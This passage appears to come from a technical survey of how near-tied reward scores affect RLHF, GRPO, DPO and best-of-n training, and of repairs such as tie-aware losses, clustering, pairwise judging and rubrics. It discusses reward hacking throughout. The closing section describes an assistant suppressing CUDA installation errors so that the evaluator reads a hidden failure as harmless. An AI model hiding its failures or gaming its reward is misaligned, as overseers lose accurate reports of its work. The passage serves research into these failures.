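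When every response fails, there may be nothing worth reinforcing. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this with a puzzle in which a model must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one branch. Their model never solved graphs with ten branches of ten nodes. Training with three methods designed for sparse rewards, which scored intermediate steps or encouraged varied attempts, also never produced a correct answer.

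Mixing in an equal number of easy graphs, with five branches of five nodes each, solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. Some other easy graphs did not work. The model learned to check two branches and stop when the graphs had only two, and it learned to look up the answer directly instead of searching when each branch had only two nodes.

When fewer than half of the responses to a problem are correct, SCOPE-RL has the policy answer a series of sub-questions first and gives credit for each correct answer up to the first mistake. Two responses that both fail the main question can then earn different rewards. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on mathematics and science was 65.9 percent, compared with 55.8 percent for ordinary GRPO. A similar method for contract summaries would check the parties, deadlines and penalties separately, which would also catch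 the wrong notice period.

### What happens to the training mix

Filtering out tied groups shifts training towards problems of medium difficulty, which often helps. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, models trained on easy and medium problems did better than models trained on the full dataset. The comparison had already excluded problems on which every response got the same score, so the harm came from problems the models rarely solved.

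A filter can also restrict training to too few prompts. Liang and colleagues found that DPS kept its share of mixed groups high by reusing a small set of prompts and leaving much of the data unused. LEEPS keeps tied prompts in its second pool because a problem that is impossible now may become solvable later, as the ten-branch graphs did. Easy problems also need an occasional check, because a policy no longer trained on them could lose the skill without any change in the training reward.

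Filtering out near-ties in a learned reward model's scores also removes the prompts on which that model is least informative. Suppose contracts make up 5 percent of the prompts, and 80 percent of contract groups are near-ties, compared with 40 percent of the others. After filtering, contracts make up 1.7 percent of the training data. The remaining contract groups are those in which the summaries differ in something that affects the score. If that is length, the policy's only direct training on contracts teaches it how long a summary should be. Developers who filter should therefore record the topics of the prompts they discard, since a topic that keeps disappearing may be one the reward model cannot judge.

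## Near-ties in preference-pair training and best-of-n selection

GRPO and similar methods need a score for every response the policy samples. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", without a separate reward model. A pair that ranks summary A above summary D looks the same in the data whether A scored higher by 0.03 or by 3.

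### What DPO does with one pair

DPO uses the first section's formula for the best policy in reverse. It treats the current policy as the best policy for some unknown reward, and works out the gap that this reward must have between A and D:

implicit gap d = β log(π(A) / ref(A)) − β log(π(D) / ref(D)),

where π is the policy's probability and ref the reference model's. Training puts d into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of a difference in scores, and minimises −log P as before.

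Suppose many people compare A with D, and a share p of them choose A. Writing σ(d) for 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), the average loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)).

Its slope is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p, which gives

d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If the labels split evenly between A and D, the best gap d is zero and the policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. If 75 percent of the labels favour A, the best gap is 1.10. The odds change by a factor of exp(d / β), so with β = 0.1 the policy's odds of A over D would be about 59,000 times the reference model's.

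Most datasets have one label per pair, so p is 1 or 0 and no finite gap minimises the loss. The push on a pair is proportional to 1 − σ(d), which falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to 0.05 at a gap of 3 but never reaches zero. Every pair starts with the same push because the policy and the reference model are identical at first. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that this holds however far apart the responses' ratings are. At the start, an arbitrary label on A and D therefore counts as much as a label on an excellent summary and a useless one.

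The problem comes from recording A as the winner, which rounds the reward model's probability of 0.5075 up to 1. If the developer used 0.5075 as the label instead, the best gap would be 0.03, the same as in RLHF.

### Adding a tie outcome

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, give an example from a popular version of the UltraFeedback dataset. Two responses both say that Ninette de Valois was a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet, and GPT-4 gave both 8.5, but the dataset labels one as chosen and the other as rejected. The two scores are identical in 12.1 percent of that dataset's pairs.

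TODO replaces the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with Rao and Kupper's tie model. For a pair with a winner the loss is −log σ(d − α), and for a tied pair it is

−log [(exp(2α) − 1) / ((1 + exp(d + α))(1 + exp(−d + α)))],

where α is the log θ of the earlier section. The second loss is lowest at d = 0, so a tie label pulls the policy back towards the reference model's odds.

The researchers trained models on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with varying shares of ties. For Mistral-7B, the scores on MT Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of 10, were:

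| Share of ties in the training data | DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 |

TODO did better in every row, but its lead was largest when there were no ties. On this model, the advantage must come mostly from α, which widens the gap the loss requires for clear winners. Ties looked more useful elsewhere. A Llama model trained with TODO scored highest, 6.91, with 20 percent ties. On human votes from a chatbot arena, when ties made up 17 percent of the data, accuracy rose from 76.8 to 78.5 percent with α = 0.1, but by only 0.3 points with α = 0.5.

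The UltraFeedback datasets had a fixed size, so each tie replaced a clear preference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead added ties to the clear pairs. A model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic quality measure scored them. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to DPO's training data, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, lowered translation quality at almost every distance from the reference model. With the tied pairs included, two tie-aware losses, one of them the same as TODO's, matched DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model.

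The same experiments show a drawback of leaving ties out. On new tied pairs, the policy trained only on clear pairs had implicit gaps with a standard deviation of 13.2, so it usually assigned a probability close to 1 to one of two equally good translations being better. When training included ties and used the Rao–Kupper loss, the standard deviation was 1.3.

For mathematics, Chen and colleagues made tied pairs by randomly choosing two of eight sampled solutions to problems on which all eight were correct. Such groups provide no learning signal for GRPO. They report in the 2025 version of their paper that the tie-aware losses outperformed DPO on mathematics too.

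### Dropping, weighting and bounding

Developers more often drop such pairs. Chen and colleagues note that the Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar responses, and that the Qwen2 team paired the responses its reward model scored highest and lowest.

A variant called ODPO keeps all pairs but uses the loss −log σ(d − Δ), where Δ grows with the difference in scores. If Δ equals that difference, a pair's initial weight in the gradient is 0.51 for a gap of 0.03 and 0.95 for a gap of 3. The clear pair gets nearly twice the weight it would get in ordinary DPO, but the near-tie's weight barely changes.

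Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), from 2023, instead penalises the squared distance between the implicit gap and one half, so a single label can't push the gap up indefinitely. If a share p of people choose A, the loss is lowest on average when the gap is p − 0.5.

Suppose one annotator chose A over D, and the reward model's scores differ by 0.03. The treatments then aim for these gaps:

| Treatment | Implicit gap that training aims for |
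|---|---|
| DPO | No limit |
| ODPO | No limit |
| IPO | 0.5 |
| DPO with 0.5075 as the label | 0.03 |
| Tie label | 0 |
| Drop the pair | None |

*ξ-DPO* (2026) reduces a pair's weight once its gap passes a chosen margin. The right margin depends on the data. A margin that worked well for a dataset with wide gaps made a model trained on data with narrow gaps perform much worse and repeat itself.

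### Whether small-gap pairs help or harm

In several experiments, near-tied pairs trained policies poorly. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with ArmoRM, and built 21 datasets by pairing responses from different points in each prompt's score distribution. A Llama model trained to prefer responses two standard deviations above the mean score over responses one standard deviation above it had a length-adjusted win rate of 34.63 percent on AlpacaEval 2. When the rejected responses came from two standard deviations below the mean, the win rate was 48.18 percent. No pairing made a model worse than before training.

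*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared sets of 5,000 pairs and also found that gaps of 3 or more worked better than gaps of 1 or 2. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) found the same for image generators.

In all three experiments, the same scorer measured the gap and determined which response won, so a small gap means an unreliable label. If each score carries independent noise of 0.1 and the true gap is 0.03, the label is wrong 42 percent of the time. With a true gap of 0.3, it is wrong 2 percent of the time.

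Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached the opposite conclusion. They measured implicit reward gaps with a model already trained on preferences, and kept the tenth of each dataset with the smallest gaps, including negative ones. Policies trained on these pairs did about as well as or better than policies trained on the full data, and beat those trained on a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points in length-adjusted win rate.

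Here the labels came from people or from other scorers. A small gap meant the selecting model could not separate the responses, but the label could still be right. If a lawyer has checked the contract and prefers response B to response A, that pair is valuable because the reward model scores them equally. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise favours pairs with gaps below 0.15, most of which match a refined solution with its first draft. The way these pairs are made gives some reason to trust the label, regardless of the gap.

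The source of the labels doesn't resolve every conflict. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) also used existing labels, and measured gaps with both a Skywork reward model and a small DPO-trained model. On three datasets, training on 2,000 pairs with near-zero gaps gave worse results than training on 2,000 random pairs, whichever model measured the gaps. Results were much worse still for pairs with strongly negative gaps, where the model scored the rejected response well above the chosen one. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was 82.9 percent with random pairs, 73.3 percent with near-zero Skywork gaps and 25.8 percent with the most negative Skywork gaps.

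Both studies used UltraFeedback, so the data alone can't explain the difference. The studies differed in which models selected the pairs and which models were trained, and *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that a pair's value depends on the model and training set-up. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives examples that cast doubt on the implicit gap as a measure of a pair's quality. The evidence against using pairs with small gaps is stronger when the same scorer produces both the gap and the label.

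In November 2026, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* raised the minimum gap from 1 to 5 on a scale of 0 to 6. The number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-adjusted win rate stayed between 36.6 and 39.0 percent. This suggests that a developer can discard many pairs with little effect on the win rate, though each setting had only one training run. The experiment didn't test the effect of including exact ties, because even the loosest setting excluded them.

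### Training towards equal probabilities

A tie label does not change the reference model's odds between two responses. If that model writes summary A twice as often as summary D, the trained policy should too. An untested proposal from 2025 would instead train the policy to produce two responses equally often when people are indifferent between them. It would also add tasks whose right answer is a distribution, such as naming a random integer from 0 to 99, and reward the policy when many draws are roughly uniform. This is meant to remove quirks the policy had picked up from arbitrary labels.

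Equal probabilities make little sense for exact texts. If each token has a probability of about one half, a 200-token summary is 2^100 times less likely than a 100-token one. Equal probabilities would have to be the target for kinds of response, such as terse and thorough summaries. The method would also depend on people being indifferent for good reasons. If they rated A and B equal because nobody had checked the notice period, the policy would learn to get the period wrong half the time.

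### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged. The developer samples n responses to a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose 16 summaries are equally good, and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. On average, the highest score will be about 1.77s above the mean. With s = 0.1, the top summary will typically score about 0.18 above the mean, even though it is no better than the rest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses this effect as the winner's curse.

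If true quality also varies, the share of the winner's lead that reflects true quality equals the reliability coefficient described earlier. That coefficient was 0.20 for noise of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in true quality. The winner of 16 responses then scores about 0.20 above the average response, but its true quality is only about 0.04 higher.

Selecting on pure noise is harmless if the noise is unrelated to anything people care about. The user gets one of 16 equally good summaries at random, and the developer has wasted the compute used to generate the other 15. The winner's score still overstates its quality, so a developer reporting quality should rescore the winners with an independent scorer.

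By contrast, even a small consistent bias can strongly affect which response wins. Suppose 10 percent of the summaries sound unusually confident, which raises their scores slightly, and all the summaries otherwise tie exactly. The best of 16 will be a confident one with probability 1 − 0.9^16, or 81 percent, regardless of the size of the bonus. If confident summaries are also more likely to leave out exceptions, selection makes the output worse on average, and in the same direction on every prompt.

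A larger n also makes selection more likely to pick a response that exploits a rare error in the reward model. If one response in a thousand exploits a flaw that earns it the top score, best-of-16 picks such a response 1.6 percent of the time and best-of-1,000 picks one 63 percent of the time. True quality can therefore rise and then fall as n grows. *Whether or Where?* (2026) argues that ordinary measures of a reward model do not show this because they average over responses that selection would never choose, while the outcome depends on the highest scores. It proposes estimating a cap on n and then validating it.

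The winner's curse also affects DPO when developers pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Among 16 equally good summaries, the expected gap between the two scores is 3.5s, and among 200 it is 5.5s. With s = 0.1, the expected gaps are 0.35 and 0.55, so a filter that drops pairs with gaps below 0.3 would usually keep a pair whose gap is entirely noise. To remove such pairs, the minimum gap has to grow with the number of samples.

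*Less is More* found signs of this problem. Pairs with the widest gap under one strong reward model were often ambiguous under another with a similar benchmark score. In three rounds of DPO on freshly sampled responses, Deng and colleagues kept only the quarter of pairs with the strongest combined support from the external and implicit gaps. For an instruction-tuned Llama model, this raised the final win rates by 2 to 4 points over training on all the pairs, both with and without the length adjustment.

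## Merging small gaps or measuring finer differences

A developer who distrusts small score gaps can treat close scores as ties or replace the scorer with one that detects finer differences. Treating them as ties is right if the four contract summaries are equally good, but not if one of them misstates the notice period. Looking for finer differences has the opposite weakness, because a judge that must pick a winner will pick one even when the responses are equally good.

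### Why a perfect ranking is not enough

Viswanathan and colleagues make the case for merging in *Discretizing Reward Models*. Most benchmarks assume that one response in each pair is better, so a reward model can do well on them while scoring equally good responses far apart. The researchers therefore split accuracy into two probabilities, each with a tolerance ε:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal responses scores higher by more than ε.
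- Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other.

A question about Wimbledon winners shows that a reward model can rank most unequal answers correctly but fail to tie most equal ones. Six right names and two wrong ones make 12 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and 16 pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong. With a tolerance of 3, Skywork ranked 10 of the 12 unequal pairs correctly but tied only 4 of the 16 equal ones. ArmoRM, with a tolerance of 0.008, ranked 7 of the 12 correctly and tied 3 of the 16. Skywork also gave a wrong name, Jack Sock, a slightly higher score than the champion Robert Farah.

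Better ranking would not fix this. Suppose quality comes in distinct levels, each worth s points more than the one below, and the reward model's score for each response is off by less than s/2 in either direction. Two responses on different levels deserve scores at least s apart, and the errors can close that gap by less than s, so the better response always scores higher. Two responses on the same level almost never tie, because their errors are almost never identical. At zero tolerance, this reward model has a discriminative ability of 100 percent and a specificity of zero.

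A tolerance helps, but only up to a point. If the quirks are spread evenly over their range and ε is measured in units of s, then for neighbouring levels

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2, and specificity = ε(2 − ε).

The average of the two is highest at ε = 2/3, where they are 78 and 89 percent. A cut-off halfway between two levels gets 100 percent on both because it uses the position of each score as well as the distance between scores.

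That result depends on the quirks never exceeding half a level and on knowing where the levels are. Viswanathan and colleagues also work out the case where the quirks follow a bell curve. By their formulas, if two levels are two standard deviations apart, the best cut-off raises specificity from 0 to 73 percent and lowers discriminative ability from 92 to 71 percent. Real reward models probably resemble this case more than the one with bounded quirks.

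### Clustering the scores

In practice nobody knows the levels, so the researchers estimate them for each group of responses:

1. Score each response four times with Monte Carlo dropout, the uncertainty estimate described earlier, switching off 2 percent of the network at random each time.
2. From the spread of those scores, calculate the probability that two responses' rewards differ by less than a margin Δ.
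3. Group the responses into clusters so that this probability is above a threshold for every pair in a cluster.
4. Rank the clusters by average score and replace the scores with consecutive whole numbers, one for each cluster.

This method works without retraining the reward model, but it made GRPO runs about 15 percent longer. The researchers chose Δ and the threshold for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts.

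Four reward models were tested on the Ties subset of RewardBench 2. Two scores counted as equal if they differed by no more than a tenth of the spread of scores for that prompt.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
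| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

The raw models scored equal answers differently more than half the time. Clustering raised specificity for all four models, but it also lowered discriminative ability by 14 points for GRM, which had the largest gain. The gain for Skywork V1 is also less certain than it looks, because in an appendix that varies the number of dropout passes, its clustered specificity is 43.6 percent with the usual four passes, hardly better than the raw model's.

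Clustering lowered every model's score on the benchmark. GRM's, for example, fell from 67.7 to 45.1. A single cluster containing both right and wrong answers fails the benchmark's accuracy requirement. Viswanathan and colleagues fairly object that the benchmark allows too much variation among right answers, but a developer for whom wrong answers are dangerous might prefer the benchmark's scoring.

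### What clustering does to a trained policy

The researchers built a reward model with a known quirk to test whether clustering keeps a policy from learning such quirks. They sorted a language model's responses by whether they solved the task and whether they hedged with words like "possibly" and "maybe". In 80 or 90 percent of the training pairs, a correct response beat an incorrect one written in the same tone. In the rest, the two responses were equally correct and the hedged one won.

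When 20 percent of the pairs rewarded hedging, a policy trained on the raw scores first got better at the tasks and then got worse as it hedged more. It first answered a riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar" and eventually put "possibly" into sentences where it made no sense. The policy trained on clustered scores settled on a casino and gave a reason, and its answer then stopped changing. Clipping extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked when 10 percent of the pairs rewarded hedging but failed badly at 20 percent.

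The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half from real chats and half from mathematics and instruction-following tasks. Four reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three benchmarks gave 24 comparisons. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them, and the other 14 showed no significant difference.

With three runs per setting, even a large difference can fail to reach statistical significance. For Skywork V2 with the stronger KL penalty, clustering lowered the average on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, from 51.6 to 33.4. One run had collapsed into answering the examples in its prompt instead of the question, and the standard deviation of 28.3 was too large for the drop to count as significant. Some of the gains from clustering were also smaller drops from the starting score. Llama scored 47.2 on MATH before this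 training. With GRM and the weaker penalty, training on raw scores lowered that to 39.5, and training on clustered scores lowered it to 45.9.

These experiments all used one base model, and all the reinforcement learning used GRPO. Viswanathan and colleagues also acknowledge that merging scores may slow learning and lower the best performance a policy can reach.

### Where clustering goes wrong

The most obvious danger of clustering is that it erases small gaps that are real. If summary B scores 0.03 above summary A because B has the right notice period, clustering gives them the same score, and the scores no longer reflect that difference.

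Clustering can also fail to remove a large quirk. If the setting for Skywork V1, Δ = 10, were applied to the Wimbledon scores with little dropout noise, Novak Djokovic would be in a higher cluster than Farah, and Farah would be in the same cluster as both wrong names. The policy would learn that naming Djokovic is better than naming Farah, though both are champions, and that naming Farah is no better than naming somebody who lost.

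The method also handles uncertainty poorly, because a wide spread lowers the probability that two rewards lie within Δ of each other and so makes merging less likely. In the earlier example, the gap between A and B averaged 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.98 in one case and 0.016 in the other. If dropout produced those figures and Δ were 1, the probability of a gap below Δ would be 69 percent in the uncertain case and almost 100 percent in the other. With a threshold of 80 percent, the method would keep A and B apart only in the case where the reward model's scores left it less clear which was better. For prompts outside the training data, a developer would want a different rule, such as sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge.

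Clustering also doesn't fix the problem caused by GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If all four contract summaries fall in one cluster, their advantages are zero. But if D falls just outside it, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, and D gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it were nonsense.

### Comparing responses side by side

The opposite approach assumes that the responses do differ in quality, but that scoring each one alone is too crude to detect it. People often find it easier to say which of two similar drafts is better than to score each out of ten, and the same may be true of models.

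In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this with image generators. Their reward models gave the images in a group nearly identical scores, and GRPO's division then produced what they call an "illusory advantage", a large update from a trivial gap. With one of these reward models, the generator gradually began making unnaturally dark pictures while its scores kept rising. With another, image quality collapsed at around step 160 and the colours became oversaturated.

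Pref-GRPO has a model compare every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. On two tests of whether images match their prompts, the results were:

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| Scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates calculated from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 |

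Converting the existing scores into win rates added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench, although the researchers report that it did much to prevent the darkening. Most of the improvement came with direct comparisons. A different model, UnifiedReward-Think, made those comparisons, so some of the improvement that the paper attributes to the pairwise format may be due to the change of judge. The gain was fairly robust, since the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92 when the researchers reversed a random 10 percent of the verdicts.

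For the contract summaries, the conversion would have no effect. A beats all three others, C beats two, B beats one and D beats none, so the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which GRPO standardises to the same advantages it calculated from the raw scores.

### Running a tournament

Comparing every pair in a group of 8 responses takes 28 comparisons, and in a group of 16 it takes 120. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues used fewer comparisons to train agents to plan trips and write research reports, tasks with no single right answer. They describe a "discriminative collapse," in which an agent's attempts become more alike as it improves, and a judge that scores them separately might put them all between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. The noise in the judge's scores can then be as large as their spread.

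Their judge reads two attempts together, in both orders, including their reasoning and tool use. In the first stage of the tournament, the judge compares one attempt, which the agent produces without random sampling, with each of the others to get a rough order. The second stage is a knockout that pairs the strongest attempt with the weakest, so that good attempts don't eliminate each other early. A group of N needs 2N − 2 comparisons, or 30 for a group of 16.

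With groups of 8, the knockout design reached an average win rate of 32.5 percent against reference plans on a travel benchmark, almost the same as the 32.9 percent from comparing every pair. Using only the first stage gave 27.8 percent, and random pairing with each attempt eliminated after two losses gave 30.2 percent.

With groups of 16, *ArenaRL* reached 41.8 percent on travel planning, compared with 16.4 for GRPO with separate marks. On research reports, the figures were 64.3 and 25.2 percent. Those gaps probably overstate the value of ranking. The judge saw only the final answers in the GRPO runs but the whole process in the *ArenaRL* runs, so the two had different information as well as different formats. The judge used in training was also one of the two that graded the results. (Overall, the automatic verdicts matched human ones 73.9 percent of the time.)

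Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) later separated these factors better in *ArenaFlow* by training the same 8-billion-parameter model with several methods and the same judge.

| Method | What the judge saw | Judge calls for eight groups of 16 | Win rate, travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, separate marks | Final answers | 128 | 16.4% |
| Pref-GRPO, all pairs | Final answers | 960 | 32.2% |
| ArenaRL, knockout | Whole process | 240 | 35.9% |
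| ArenaFlow | Whole process | 248 | 55.4% |

GRPO and Pref-GRPO had the same judge, preliminary training and material to judge, so the rise from 16.4 to 32.2 percent is good evidence that comparing responses side by side found real differences that scoring them separately had missed. (ArenaRL's figure is lower than before because this run skipped the preliminary training on example plans.) Besides ranking responses, ArenaFlow uses its judge to identify the steps that decided each comparison, which then get extra credit, and to write down strategies that the agent can reuse. Without the stored strategies, its win rate fell to 41.2 percent.

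### What happens when the responses really are equal

None of these experiments included groups of responses known to be equally good, and the formulas suggest such groups could be a problem. *ArenaRL* converts the final ranking into evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0 and then standardises them. In a group of 16, the winner always gets an advantage of +1.63 and the last-placed response −1.63, whether the winner was far better or the judge had no basis for ranking the responses.

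Random choices between equally good responses mostly cancel out over many updates, but a consistent bias does not. If eight summaries are equally good and the judge slightly favors longer ones, the longest wins every comparison and the shortest loses every one. This pushes the policy toward longer summaries as strongly as a large preference would.

*Pref-GRPO* argues that win rates avoid the illusory advantage because they spread out from 0 to 1. This spread does prevent division by a tiny number, and the ranking is more likely to be meaningful. But the method still standardises the win rates, so a forced ranking of equally good responses produces advantages as large as those from the bunched scores it replaced.

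Letting the judge declare ties is an obvious remedy, but it isn't enough on its own. Suppose the judge compares eight summaries in pairs, calls ties in 27 of the 28 comparisons, and names a winner in the other. If a tie counts as half a win, the winner's rate is 0.57, the loser's is 0.43, and everyone else's is 0.5. Standardising these rates turns that one win into advantages of +2 for the winner and −2 for the loser. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give +0.07 and −0.07.

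*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which trains language models on moral arguments, combines both changes. It fits Rao and Kupper's tie model to the tournament results and calculates advantages by subtracting the average of the other responses, without dividing by the standard deviation. If every comparison is a tie, the estimated strengths are equal and the ranking contributes nothing to the update.

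However, the method also subtracts a length penalty. When all the strengths are equal, only this penalty separates the responses, like the small added rewards described earlier. The penalty uses standardised lengths, so a spread of five words counts as much as a spread of five hundred, although here its weight limits the harm.

### Scoring by explicit criteria

A comparison can show that B is better than A without showing why. A rubric, which is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, makes the reasons explicit. A language model checks each criterion, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For the contract prompt, the rubric might give 5 points for the right notice period, 3 for both parties' duties and 2 for the penalty clause. Summary A, which misstates the notice period but gets the rest right, would score 0.5, and a summary that gets all three right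 would score 1.

Rubrics easily produce exact ties, because any two responses that meet the same criteria get the same score. That is useful when the responses are equally good, but it also means a short rubric can't separate a very good response from an excellent one. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the worst distinction to lose.

Their argument starts from the formula for the best policy, in which each response's probability grows with exp(score / β). If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, a response that scores 0.95 gets about 90 times the boost of one that scores 0.5. Mistakes among high-scoring responses therefore dominate the result. In their calculations, a scorer that ranked the top tenth of responses correctly but misgraded much of the rest came close to the best achievable win rate once the policy had moved a moderate distance from the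 reference model. With a scorer that reversed the order at the top, the win rate was fine at first and then fell sharply.

To refine a rubric, they collect responses from strong models and score them with the current version. They then show the top two to GPT-4.1, ask what distinguishes them, and turn the answer into new or sharper criteria. Repeating this moves the rubric's attention towards better and better responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on the resulting scores, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the model:

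| Responses used to refine the rubric | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair from a good model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair from a better model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs from the better model | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the outcome. The researchers used one model for both so that differences in taste between two judges could not affect the comparison, but this makes the win rates weak evidence of what other readers would think. HealthBench is a more independent check because experts wrote its criteria. The HealthBench score rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones.

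The refinement step carries the same risk as a forced ranking. A language model asked what distinguishes two excellent summaries will usually name a difference, and if they are equally good, it may add a criterion about headings or tone. It would be sensible to let the model answer that no difference matters, and to have a lawyer review the criteria for contracts. A person can read a rubric and remove a bad criterion, but can't do this with a reward model's weights.

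### Keeping qualities separate

Different responses can also get similar scores because a single score adds together qualities that pull in opposite directions. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a preference model that compares responses along several learned dimensions, three in the main experiments. For each dimension, the method calculates how far a response beats the rest of its group and standardises the results. It then adds the standardised results in a weighted sum to get the advantage. If the policy starts to vary mainly along one dimension, which can be a sign of reward hacking, a monitor reduces that dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

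Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with this method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9 percent when trained using GRPO with an ordinary reward model built from the same data. With only one dimension, the method reached 44.2 percent, so most of the gain came from having several. The monitor added 3.7 points after three passes through the prompts and 8.7 after five.

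The method sets a dimension's advantages to zero only if the responses tie exactly on that dimension. Suppose four summaries differ widely in accuracy but hardly at all in tone. After standardising, both sets of advantages have a variance of 1, so if the weights are similar, a meaningless difference in tone counts about as much as a serious error. GRPO's problem with near-ties therefore reappears within each dimension. Umer and colleagues recognise this limit, noting that standardising amplifies whatever biases the preference model has and that no reweighting can recover a quality the model doesn't represent.

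### Which repair suits which cause

| Cause of the near-tie | Merging small gaps | Side-by-side comparison | Explicit criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Suitable | Invents a ranking unless ties are allowed | Suitable, if the criteria ignore trivia |
| Opposed preferences | Avoids an arbitrary winner but leaves both groups unserved | Takes a side unless the judge knows who the reader is | Can state what each kind of reader needs |
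| Missing coverage | Hides the gap in the data | Helps if the judge knows the subject | Helps if the author of the criteria knows the subject |
| Omitted quality | Leaves it omitted | Helps only if the judge checks it | Helps only if a criterion names it |
| Near-identical texts | Suitable, but better responses are still missing | Wastes judge calls | Gives a tie |

These repairs struggle most when the reward model misses a quality entirely, because several of them only rearrange information the scorer already has. If the scores don't depend on whether a summary gets the notice period right, clustering them, converting them into win rates or spacing them further apart won't penalize the policy for getting it wrong. Scoring separate dimensions doesn't help either, unless one of them happens to reflect this kind of accuracy. A new judge can help, but a different format is not enough. If the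 judge compares the summaries without seeing the contract, it will rank them confidently by style, and the policy may learn the error faster than it would have from a tie.

A developer could also combine these repairs by merging small gaps by default and running comparisons or applying a rubric where a hidden difference is likely or would do harm if missed. Scoring a group of 16 responses takes 16 calls and a knockout tournament takes 30, so adding a tournament for a tenth of the groups would raise the average from 16 calls per group to 19.

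## When the human judges cannot tell the responses apart either

All of these repairs need a person or a model that can recognise the better response, and sometimes there isn't one. In the example of the two contract summaries, A presents a penalty clause as binding and B warns that it may not be. B is better because a recent court ruling has made such clauses void, but a lawyer who has not heard of the ruling sees both summaries as competent.

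If such lawyers split evenly, the reward model learns a gap of zero. But they might favour A, the worse summary, because it sounds more confident. If 60 percent choose it for that reason, the best-fitting gap is 0.41 in its favour. In either case, more of their labels will only confirm the gap.

### Learning from what evaluators can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem by separating what happened from what the evaluator observed. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and compares responses by their expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then learns

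score of an outcome = sum over possible outcomes of (evaluator's belief in that outcome, given the observation) × (its true value).

Two outcomes that look the same to the evaluator therefore get the same score, however much their true values differ.

In one of their examples, an assistant is supposed to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, and the evaluator sees only a log file. The assistant can skip the installation, try it with normal logging, or try it with a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose the outcomes have the values below, and an evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden failure.

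| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | Success | 6 | 6 |
| Installation failed, error shown | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −1 |
| Installation skipped | Nothing | 0 | −1 |

The empty log looks worth 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1 in both cases, so the reward model gives a hidden failure and a skipped installation the same score, although the hidden failure is worse by 5.

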